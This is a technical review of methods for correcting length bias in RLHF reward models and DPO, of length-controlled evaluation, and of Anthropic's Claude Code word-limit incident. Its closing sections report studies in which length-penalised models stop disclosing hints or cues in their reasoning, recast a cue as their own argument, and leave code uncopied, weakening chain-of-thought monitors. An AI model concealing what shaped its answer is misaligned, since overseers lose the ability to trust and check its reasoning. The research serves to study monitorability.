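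The Stack result is the best evidence that correcting the reward can shorten answers without making them worse. The policy's answers were 27% shorter than the SFT model's and still beat standard PPO's in 57% of comparisons, a statistically significant margin. A judge that preferred long answers would have favoured standard PPO.

Part of that margin may have come from truncation, though. Most of the standard policy's answers on Stack were probably cut off at the 256-token limit, and a complete short answer has an advantage over an unfinished long one. The result also did not hold on RLCD, where the reward model's scores still correlated with length after balancing and the policy lost to standard PPO.

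### A small model that absorbs the length signal

Shen and colleagues leave the data unchanged and train two reward models together. The main one has 7 billion parameters. The other has 560 million, a higher learning rate, and random noise added to its input. The noise blurs the meaning of the text but not its length, so the small model should learn mainly crude features such as length. They fit the combined output of the two models to people's choices, then discard the small model and run PPO with the main one.

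The method changes how much the main model learns from each pair. In a simplified version, the combined model adds the two models' score gaps, and the update is proportional to the probability it gives to the answer people rejected. Suppose the main model scores both answers equally and the small model scores the longer one 2 points higher. The combined model then gives the longer answer a probability of 0.88. If people preferred the longer answer, the update has a weight of only 0.12. If they preferred the shorter one, the weight is 0.88, so the main model learns most from pairs where length predicts the wrong choice.

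On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF), the average answer length of a policy built on Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, rose from 513 before PPO to 689 after standard PPO, but only to 586 after PPO with the corrected reward. The paper gives no unit, but these are almost certainly characters, since generation stopped at 512 tokens and the counts beside the sample answers match characters. The correction removed nearly 60% of the increase under standard PPO, and 55% on a second dataset.

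PPO with only the small model as the reward produced answers with an average length of 684, almost the same as with standard PPO, so the small model captured something that lengthens answers. The correction to the main model was only partial, since the rank correlation between score and length for the Alpaca-based reward model fell only from 0.179 to 0.135.

Human annotators gave the corrected policy a win rate of 57.47% against standard PPO, counting a tie as half a win, and 54.23% against the SFT model. GPT-4 gave it 59.56% and 56.42%, respectively. The responses are unlikely to be too short, since every policy Shen and colleagues tested wrote longer responses on average than the SFT model. However, they acknowledge that the annotators saw only a limited number of samples.

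### Estimating the length bonus and subtracting it

Huang and colleagues correct the scores of a finished reward model without retraining it. In the simplest version, they average the scores of all answers of about the same length and treat that average as the length bonus:

$$\hat{Q}(x,y) = R(x,y) - \bar{R}(|y|)$$

Suppose a 900-character answer scores 1.4 and answers of about that length average 1.1, while a 300-character answer scores 0.9 and answers of about that length average 0.4. Subtracting the averages gives corrected scores of 0.3 and 0.5, so the shorter answer now ranks higher. A more robust version fits a straight line to the scores of answers of similar length, gives the closest in length the most weight, and discounts outliers. Correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor.

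This version reduced the average correlation with length to 0.023, and it changed weakly biased reward models less than strongly biased ones. Huang and colleagues achieved the paper's headline gain, a 3.11-point rise in average accuracy on RewardBench, by applying the correction on top of a flat penalty.

They also used corrected scores to choose preferred and dispreferred answers for DPO. Compared with using uncorrected scores, this raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 7 for Gemma-2-9B, and they report that answers kept roughly their original length. DPO lowered the models' scores on eight general benchmarks, but the drop was smaller with either the correction or the flat penalty. These tests showed no sign of over-shortening, but they did not measure missing content.

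The method assumes that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. Where this is false, the subtraction removes credit for real quality. For example, if thorough answers to a set of medical questions are both longer and better, the average score at their length includes some credit for thoroughness, and subtracting that average removes this credit from each answer.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduces FiMi-RM, a method that learns during training how reward scores vary with length. The first stage trains an ordinary reward model. The second trains a small network to predict that model's scores from length alone. The third trains the two in turn, switching every eight steps. The reward model learns to match people's choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions, and the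 small network learns to fit whatever length effect remains.

The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then became much flatter and in places fell slightly. The invented bonus at the start of this section has roughly the same shape, and a penalty set to match the bias in short answers would penalise long ones too much. However, the turning point probably depends on the dataset, and the curve can't be used to tell a length bonus from a real rise in quality as very short answers become complete.

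Zhao and colleagues compared the resulting reward models, then used each to relabel 8,000 pairs for DPO. The table gives the figures for Qwen2.5-7B. Its last column is the win rate against the SFT model, adjusted for the judge's preference for length.

| | Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer | DPO answer length in tokens | Adjusted win rate |
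|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 58.6% |
| Flat penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 58.9% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 62.2% |

FiMi-RM's accuracy rose by nearly 9 points on pairs where the shorter answer was better and fell by 7 where the longer one was. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop only to the reward model giving up a shortcut, since ranking by length alone would score 100% on the pairs where the longer answer was better. That is a fair reason to discount the standard model's 80.7% on those pairs, but it doesn't show that the answers FiMi-RM newly misranked were merely long. Some may have been preferred because they included a needed explanation.

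The policies show little damage from this. Answers were almost a third shorter than with the standard reward model, and the unadjusted win rate also rose, from 61.7% to 67.3%. The score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, rose from 4.44 to 4.82, and accuracy on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, rose from 17.4% to 19.0%. Results with Gemma2-9B were in the same direction. The paper does not give the SFT models' answer lengths, so it is unclear whether any policy gave shorter answers than the SFT model it started from. Zhao and colleagues concede that people may have good reasons to prefer longer answers, for example when a user asks for detail.

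### Training pairs that separate length from content

Kim and colleagues avoid assuming that quality and length are unrelated by using artificial pairs. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini change either the length, for example by adding or removing filler, or the content, such as by replacing correct details with wrong ones. A classifier checked whether each rewrite had preserved the meaning.

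Kim and colleagues used the variants that differ only in length to test whether length decided a reward model's preference. If the model prefers long answer $A$ to short answer $B$, but prefers $B$ once $A$ has been condensed to $B$'s length, then length probably decided the original choice. They flagged the 47.4% of pairs in which more than half of the variants reversed the preference. For these pairs they added the condensed version of $A$ to the training data, labelled as worse than $B$. They also added variants with degraded content, labelled as worse than the original answer of the same length. The final set had 412,286 pairs.

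The labels on the degraded variants are fairly reliable because the researchers know which answer they made worse. The labels on the condensed variants are less reliable because they come from a reference reward model rather than from people, and the classifier may not detect that a condensed answer has lost a detail. These labels also always count against the answer that was originally longer, so mistakes in them would teach the reward model to undervalue content that usually appears in long answers.

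The policies trained with PPO nevertheless did well on AlpacaEval. The win rates below are against Llama-2-7B-chat, and the lengths are probably in characters, the unit that AlpacaEval normally uses:

| | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 2,061 | 25.7% | 17.0% |
| PPO, standard reward model | 2,048 | 28.5% | 19.0% |
| PPO, ODIN | 1,026 | 11.3% | 12.2% |
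| PPO, counterfactual pairs | 1,118 | 32.6% | 37.2% |

The policy trained on counterfactual pairs wrote 46% less than the SFT model and won more often even without an adjustment for length. ODIN's answers were almost as short but won about a third as often, so comparing length alone would have missed the difference. Kim and colleagues rebuilt ODIN on a 3-billion-parameter model, so its poor result here does not contradict the better one Chen and colleagues got with a larger model.

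The counterfactual policy's large improvement is hard to explain, because its reward model did not look much better than the others. On the first version of RewardBench, the corrected reward model was right 50.6% of the time and the uncorrected one 48.6%, both close to chance. On real conversations in which people preferred a much shorter answer, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. The training had removed a strong preference for the wrong answer on those pairs, but the reward model still did no better than chance.

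### Letting the prompt decide how much length counts

The methods so far aim for a reward that ignores length on every prompt. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that this overcorrects, because the length people prefer depends on the question. Some questions call for a detailed explanation and others for a direct reply. A reward model that ignores length everywhere will undervalue long answers where people rightly want them.

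Their reward model begins with separate quality and length heads, like ODIN's. But instead of discarding the length score $r^L$, it adds it back with a weight that depends on the prompt:

$$R(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + w(x)\,r^L(x,y)$$

A third head calculates $w(x)$ from the prompt alone. In an invented example, a short answer has a quality score of 1.0 and a length score of 0.2, and a long answer has 0.8 and 0.7. With $w = 0.1$, which might suit a request for a date, the short answer scores higher in total, 1.02 to 0.87. With $w = 0.8$, which might suit a request for an explanation, the long answer scores higher, 1.36 to 1.16.

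Training fits the combined score to people's choices and separates the two heads as ODIN does. An additional term trains each head to predict those choices on its own.

Bu and colleagues tested the method on WebGPT with Vicuna-7B, together with balanced data and ODIN:

| | Overall accuracy | Errors when people preferred the longer answer | Errors when people preferred the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
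| Standard reward model | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Prompt-weighted length | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

The error rates can be used to estimate how often each reward model scores the longer answer higher. Singhal and colleagues found that people preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs in this dataset. If that figure applies here, the standard model scored the longer answer higher about 73% of the time. The share was 59% with prompt-weighted length and 48% with balanced data or ODIN. The 48% estimate is below the human figure, which supports the claim that the earlier corrections overshot.

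These results do not show that the method applies the preference for length to the right prompts. A reward model that gave length the same moderate weight on every prompt might also reach 59%, but Bu and colleagues do not report that comparison. Their model seems to have learned a little more than a compromise between the extremes, because it picked the longer answer 23 percentage points more often when people preferred it than when they did not, compared with 16 to 18 points for the other three.

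The names of the two groups of pairs can also mislead. Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" if people preferred the longer answer and "length-neutral" if they preferred the shorter one. The labels describe how two answers compared, not what the question requires, so the same question could fall in either group depending on which answers the annotators saw.

Bu and colleagues tested more directly whether their model adapts to the prompt, using questions from four online forums on academic life, cooking, baking and legal advice. They lengthened one answer in each pair and shortened the other, then measured how much the reward model's accuracy depended on which answer they had lengthened. Across the forums, their model's dependence on length tracked the correlation between length and human ratings more closely than the standard model's or ODIN's did, although four forums are a small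 sample.

They then trained policies with PPO, and GPT-4o compared each with the policy from the standard reward model, whose answers averaged 261, presumably in tokens. Each cell in the last three columns gives wins, ties and losses in percent:

| | Average length | All prompts | People had preferred the longer answer | People had preferred the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 198 | 16; 34; 50 | 12; 36; 52 | 20; 32; 48 |
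| Balanced data | 125 | 25; 30; 45 | 20; 24; 56 | 30; 36; 34 |
| ODIN | 206 | 28; 41; 31 | 26; 34; 40 | 30; 48; 22 |
| Prompt-weighted length | 228 | 37; 35; 28 | 40; 30; 30 | 34; 40; 26 |

The policy trained on balanced data probably made its answers too short, even without a length penalty. They were 37% shorter than the SFT model's. The policy roughly matched the standard policy on prompts where people had preferred the shorter answer, but lost badly where they had preferred the longer one. A judge that always favours long answers would have marked it down in both groups. On Stack, balancing had shortened answers by a similar amount but improved quality, so the effect of balancing depends on what else the reward model can learn from the data.

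ODIN's answers were slightly longer than the SFT model's but showed a milder form of the same pattern, losing more often than they won in one group and doing the reverse in the other. Prompt-weighted length had more wins than losses in both groups.

That advantage is less certain than the harm from balancing. Every percentage in the two groups is an even number, which suggests each group has only 50 prompts. With 100 prompts in total, 37 wins against 28 losses could easily be chance, while 25 wins against 45 losses is less likely to be.

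Accuracy did not improve consistently either. In the four other tests, the method did better than balanced data and ODIN, but in three of them it did worse than the standard reward model. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to 59.1% on Stack, from 64.5% to 63.3% with Llama-3-8B, and from 63.3% to 62.9% with Vicuna-13B. It rose from 63.4% to 65.1% on a set of multi-turn conversations. Bu and colleagues also report that in preliminary experiments, some combinations of model and dataset showed no exploitation of length at all.

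Another objection, which more data of the same kind would not settle, is that the weight $w(x)$ comes from the same preference labels as the rest of the reward. If annotators choose longer answers to hard questions because they cannot judge the content and take length as a sign of effort, the model will learn a high weight for those questions and treat the bias as a legitimate preference.

### Correcting length inside DPO

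DPO has no separate reward model to correct. One solution, which both Huang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used, is to let a corrected reward model relabel the pairs. Park and colleagues instead put the length term into the DPO loss. They begin with a reward of $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$, where $r$ is the reward behind people's choices. The best policy under a KL penalty is then the one given earlier, with $\alpha$ in place of $\lambda$. Solving that formula for $r$ gives

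$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha|y| + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y^- \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y^+| - |y^-|\big)\right)$$

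where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary DPO. The plus sign may look wrong for a length penalty, but it has the right effect. When the preferred answer is longer, the last term already explains part of the preference, and the policy has less left to learn from the pair. The term does the job of Shen and colleagues' small model, using a fixed amount per token instead of a learned score. In DPO, then, subtracting a flat penalty from the reward is the same operation as removing a length bias from the labels, provided the bias is a straight line with slope $\alpha$.

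The size of each update is proportional to one minus the probability that the loss assigns to the correct choice. At the start of training the policy equals the SFT model, so only the length term counts. For two answers 100 tokens apart, the weights are:

| $\alpha$ | Preferred answer is longer | Preferred answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.005 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
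| 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

As $\alpha$ grows, training gives less weight to pairs in which people chose the longer answer. No single pair pushes the policy toward the answer people rejected, but many pairs together can. Suppose people who compare two such answers choose the longer one 73% of the time. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the 73% of labels that favour the longer answer each have a weight of 0.27 and the other 27% each have a weight of 0.73, so they cancel, and the policy keeps the SFT model's relative probabilities. At any higher $\alpha$, training makes the shorter answer more likely relative to the longer one, even though most people prefer the longer one.

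A large $\alpha$ also moves the policy further from the SFT model. When the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the difference between the two log-ratios must reach $100\alpha/\beta$ before the weight falls back to 0.5. At $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the difference is 10, so the ratio of the shorter answer's probability to the longer one's is about 22,000 times what it was under the SFT model. SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens and has no length term to tune.

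Park and colleagues report that win rates in dialogue and summarization tests improved by up to 20% when they controlled for length. The dialogue runs described earlier used $\alpha = 0.01$, and their answers stayed slightly longer than the SFT model's. Those runs therefore give little evidence about over-shortening, which the formula predicts at higher values of $\alpha$.

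## How to tell a concise answer from an incomplete one

Researchers who shorten a model's answers usually report average length and win rate. Average length doesn't measure content, and judges biased toward longer answers mark down good short answers as well as incomplete ones.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark changes when it is asked for shorter or longer answers. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. When they told the baseline model to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell from 50% to 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. The win rate cannot show whether the concise answers lost because they left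 things out or because the judge preferred longer text.

### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois and colleagues' remedy is to estimate what the win rate would be if the two models' answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices, so that the probability of model $m$ beating baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ is

$$\text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{|z_m| - |z_b|}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

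$z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their length difference. The $\theta$ terms stand for each model's general quality, and $\phi$ for how strongly the judge's choices follow length. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, $\gamma_x$, which affects some models more than others. Because tanh levels off, a huge length difference has little more effect than a large one.

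The length-controlled win rate drops the length term and averages the rest over all instructions:

$$100 \times \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{logistic}\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise, ordinary and detailed prompts. An older GPT-4 model, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places in the ranking. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although this improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

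Kim and colleagues still reported the measure in 2026, but it does not fully remove the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a Llama-3-8B model trained to follow length instructions. Changing only the requested length moved the model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. The paper argues that many questions have no clear expected length, and proposes stating a limit in the prompt and testing whether the model keeps to it. This makes the expected length clear, but an answer can stay within the limit and still leave something out.

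A more serious problem for detecting over-shortening is that the length correction can hide omissions. Dubois and colleagues fit $\phi$ separately for each model, so if a model's shorter answers lose because they leave things out, the regression can attribute those losses to length.

For example, suppose $\phi = 1.3$, and an answer is one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's but equal to it on the other terms. The length term is about −1, which gives the answer a 27% chance of winning, compared with 50% when the term is removed. Removing it is right if the judge just disliked a short answer, but wrong if the answer left out the safe dose of a medicine. The formula has no term for missing content, so it makes the same correction in both cases.

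Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They then added a weak constraint on $\phi$ so that the regression would attribute poor results to the model before attributing them to length. This lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary one. Another correction averages two win rates, one for prompts where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one for prompts where it is shorter. The same truncation raised that score by 40.8 points.

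Few real policies produce answers like these, and Dubois and colleagues report that the constraint hardly affects ordinary models. But a developer who adds a length penalty may produce a milder version of the same pattern, in which the weak answers are also the short ones. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes people want to compare answers as if they had equal length. That comparison is wrong when a question needs a long answer.

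### Checking what an answer contains

A more direct test is to write down what an answer needs before looking at any answers. For a question about taking two medicines together, the list might include whether they interact, the safe dose, and which symptoms need a doctor. An evaluator then marks each point as present or absent:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{required points stated correctly}}{\text{required points}}$$

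Coverage falls when an answer loses its only mention of a dose, but not when it loses a repeated sentence. It doesn't penalize padding, so an answer that includes everything, relevant or not, can score well. Wu and colleagues' policy raised its completeness score this way, by copying large amounts of text from its sources. Coverage is therefore most useful alongside length and a count of false statements.

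Average coverage can also hide the most important omission. An answer with nine of ten required points has 90% coverage even if the missing point is the warning. Evaluators can mark some points as essential and count the answers that miss at least one of them.

Another way to make the list is to split a trusted reference answer into separate factual claims and check how many of them the new answer contains. This is quicker, but a concise answer will look incomplete if the reference contains irrelevant facts, and the test will not detect a missing exception if the reference omits it too.

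Human raters can judge completeness directly if they are asked, "Does this answer contain everything the user needs?" Asking which answer they prefer mixes completeness with style and length. In the *ODIN* experiment, students chose the answer they preferred at matched lengths, which controls for length but does not show whether either answer was complete. Wu and colleagues did ask human judges to compare completeness. Raters who don't know the subject may still not notice that an answer leaves out an exception, so they may need a checklist or expert knowledge.

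### When the averages look healthy

In this invented example, a developer tests a model on 80 easy and 20 hard questions before and after training with a length penalty, and measures coverage with a checklist.

| | Tokens before | Tokens after | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 easy questions | 300 | 280 | 85% | 95% |
| 20 hard questions | 800 | 400 | 80% | 45% |
| All 100 questions | 400 | 304 | 84% | 85% |

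Answers to hard questions now contain fewer than half of the required points, even though they are still longer than answers to easy questions. The averages don't show this problem and look like a success, since answers overall are 24% shorter and cover slightly more.

Splitting real results by difficulty can reveal losses at either end. Lee and colleagues' penalised models lost most on harder problems. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, found the largest losses on the easiest set. Here $\alpha$ is the strength of their penalty on correct answers, and each cell gives accuracy and average tokens for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

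| | GSM8K (easiest) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.6%; 1,626 | 93.3%; 4,044 | 55.7%; 13,173 |
| No length penalty | 93.6%; 1,346 | 92.7%; 3,340 | 53.7%; 11,725 |
| $\alpha = 0.2$ | 88.9%; 249 | 88.3%; 1,978 | 53.3%; 9,209 |
| $\alpha = 0.4$ | 82.3%; 106 | 83.3%; 1,719 | 51.3%; 9,832 |

At $\alpha = 0.4$, accuracy was 11.3 points lower than with unpenalised training on GSM8K, but only 2.4 points lower on AIME. Arora and Zanette describe the larger reductions in length on easy problems as the model adapting its reasoning to difficulty. The response lengths support this, but shortening responses by over 90% on GSM8K evidently removed some reasoning that the model needed.

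Individual samples can mislead in the same way as averages. When asked for 1 + 1, the original model produced more than a page of reasoning, which covered number lines, Boolean algebra and Roman numerals. The model trained at $\alpha = 0.4$ used three sentences of reasoning, which is clearly an improvement, but that model also lost 11.3 points on GSM8K.

Comparing a length-penalized model only with its starting model can also hide a loss of accuracy. Arora and Zanette's smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 76.3% to 79.5% on GSM8K when trained with a length penalty of $\alpha = 0.2$, but reached 85.8% when trained without one.

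### A word limit in Claude Code

In April 2026, an instruction to be brief reduced the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used programming assistant, and Anthropic's usual tests did not detect the decline. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the instruction, which limited text between tool calls (actions such as reading a file or running a command) to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more detail.

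Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt to make a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, less verbose. The instruction did not change the model's weights, as a training penalty would have. Anthropic found no regressions in several weeks of internal testing and released the change on April 16. After users complained about quality, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

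The complaints are poor evidence about the word limit because a lower default level of reasoning and a bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning had also affected Claude Code since March. Anthropic also says the word limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. The 3% drop is more specific evidence, but it comes from a single evaluation whose tasks Anthropic does not describe.

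The exception for tasks that require more detail did not prevent the loss, possibly because it applied only to final responses. The 25-word limit on text between tool calls had no exception, and that text may include plans and observations that help the model with its next step. Anthropic did not test this explanation. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the prompt.

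### Omissions from the written reasoning

People who oversee a reasoning model can read its written reasoning to see what influenced its answer, so an omission there can matter even if the final answer is complete. When training rewards only the answer, mentioning an influence adds length without increasing the reward, so a length penalty might train the model to leave it out.

An informal two-week research project in early 2026 tested this and found the opposite. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B with a variant of GRPO on about 2,400 mathematics problems, using Arora and Zanette's penalty. They then gave the models 5,000 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that favoured one option, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor. When a model switched to the hinted option, the researchers used another model to judge whether the reasoning gave the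 hint as a reason for the choice.

The share of such disclosures rose with penalty strength and the number of training steps, roughly in line with how much the reasoning had shrunk on MATH-500. The original model's disclosure rate already varied with length, so the researchers calculated how much the rate would have changed because of length alone. This left about 59% of the increase at the strongest penalty unexplained, and they found no convincing reason for it.

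The researchers say this contradicts Arora and Zanette, who they say found that length penalties reduce faithfulness. The February 2025 version of that paper does not test faithfulness, so the finding presumably comes from a later version. The researchers report that the earlier test searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". When they applied this criterion to Arora and Zanette's trained models, they matched the earlier results on all but one, so the disagreement is mostly about what counts as disclosure.

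A keyword search gives credit to a model that mentions the professor's view, says it will work independently, and then follows the hint anyway. The project's judge did not give credit in such cases. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of 100 responses mention the hint before training and 25 of those give it as a reason. If 45 mention it after training and 35 of those give it as a reason, admissions have risen even though mentions have fallen. The results also changed considerably depending on where the hint appeared in the prompt.

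The same models took more shortcuts. Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one error. Its accuracy fell from 94% to 84% after training with the penalty, though with 100 attempts per model, chance could explain some of this difference. In half of the wrong answers, the model had checked whole paragraphs instead of individual words. It returned to its original method when told to work step by step.

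In two programming tasks that asked for the full file, the model with the heaviest length penalty often stopped before copying the rest of the code. It made the important edits, and its performance recovered when the researchers moved code that needed editing to the end. A model that read only the written reasoning could not detect the decision to leave code out. Refusals to help with fraud and deception also became shorter and included fewer explanations, while the overall refusal rate changed little.

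On 100 ordinary chat requests, by contrast, a judge found no clear change in hallucination, confusion, tone or the amount of information. The information category counted both too little and too much, so a fall in padding could have hidden a rise in omissions. All the models were small, and the researchers could not shorten output below about 15% of the original length without losing capability, so the effect of stronger compression is unknown.

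However, the website NeuronFeed describes a study in which a monitor's detection of misleading hints fell from 69% to 49% after Qwen3-14B's reasoning was compressed. The compressed reasoning mentioned hints far less often than full reasoning that the researchers had cut to the same length by deleting random sentences. If this second-hand account is accurate, training selectively removed mentions of the hint.

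A broader comparison suggests that the result depends on what overseers want to learn from the reasoning. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B with three kinds of length pressure: a hard token limit, a target length stated in the prompt, and the Kimi k1.5 length reward. They tested target lengths of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which makes 15 settings across the three models.

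They measured faithfulness by whether reading a model's reasoning on one question helps other models predict its answer to a similar question. If $a_{\text{no}}$ is the predictors' accuracy without the reasoning and $a_{\text{cot}}$ their accuracy with it, the score is

$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

The score is the share of errors that reasoning removes, so an improvement in accuracy from 70% to 79% gives a score of 30%. The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. For Olmo3-7B with a target length, reasoning shrank by about 70% and the score dropped from 38.4% to around 21%. But the Kimi reward shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

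Most of the loss came from inconsistent answers rather than missing text. Trained models more often gave different answers when asked the same question again, and no explanation can make an inconsistent model predictable. In a diabetes task, the original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others. With a 1,000-token budget, it answered yes for about half of the patients with prediabetic levels and a quarter of those with normal ones. It still named glucose as the main factor in its reasoning, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably.

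Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested monitorability, meaning whether a monitor that reads only the reasoning can tell that something in the prompt changed the answer. The score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for false alarms. When the influence was the user's own opinion, no trained model fell more than 0.08 below its original score, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. On medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a wrong option, most models lost 0.1 or less, but all three models at the 512-token budget lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

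The two Qwen models hid the cue in different ways. Among responses that gave the cued answer, the monitor judged that Qwen3-8B ignored the cue in 40%, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with its own clinical argument. It did this in 37% of cases, up from 11%. A keyword search would count those responses as disclosures, although they conceal the reason for the answer.

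The loss of monitorability correlated more closely with how much training had shortened the reasoning relative to the original model than with absolute length. Olmo3-7B at the smallest budget wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B trained with a hard limit, but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. A minimum token count would therefore be a poor safeguard. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test complex tasks in which a model takes many actions, where reading the reasoning may matter most.
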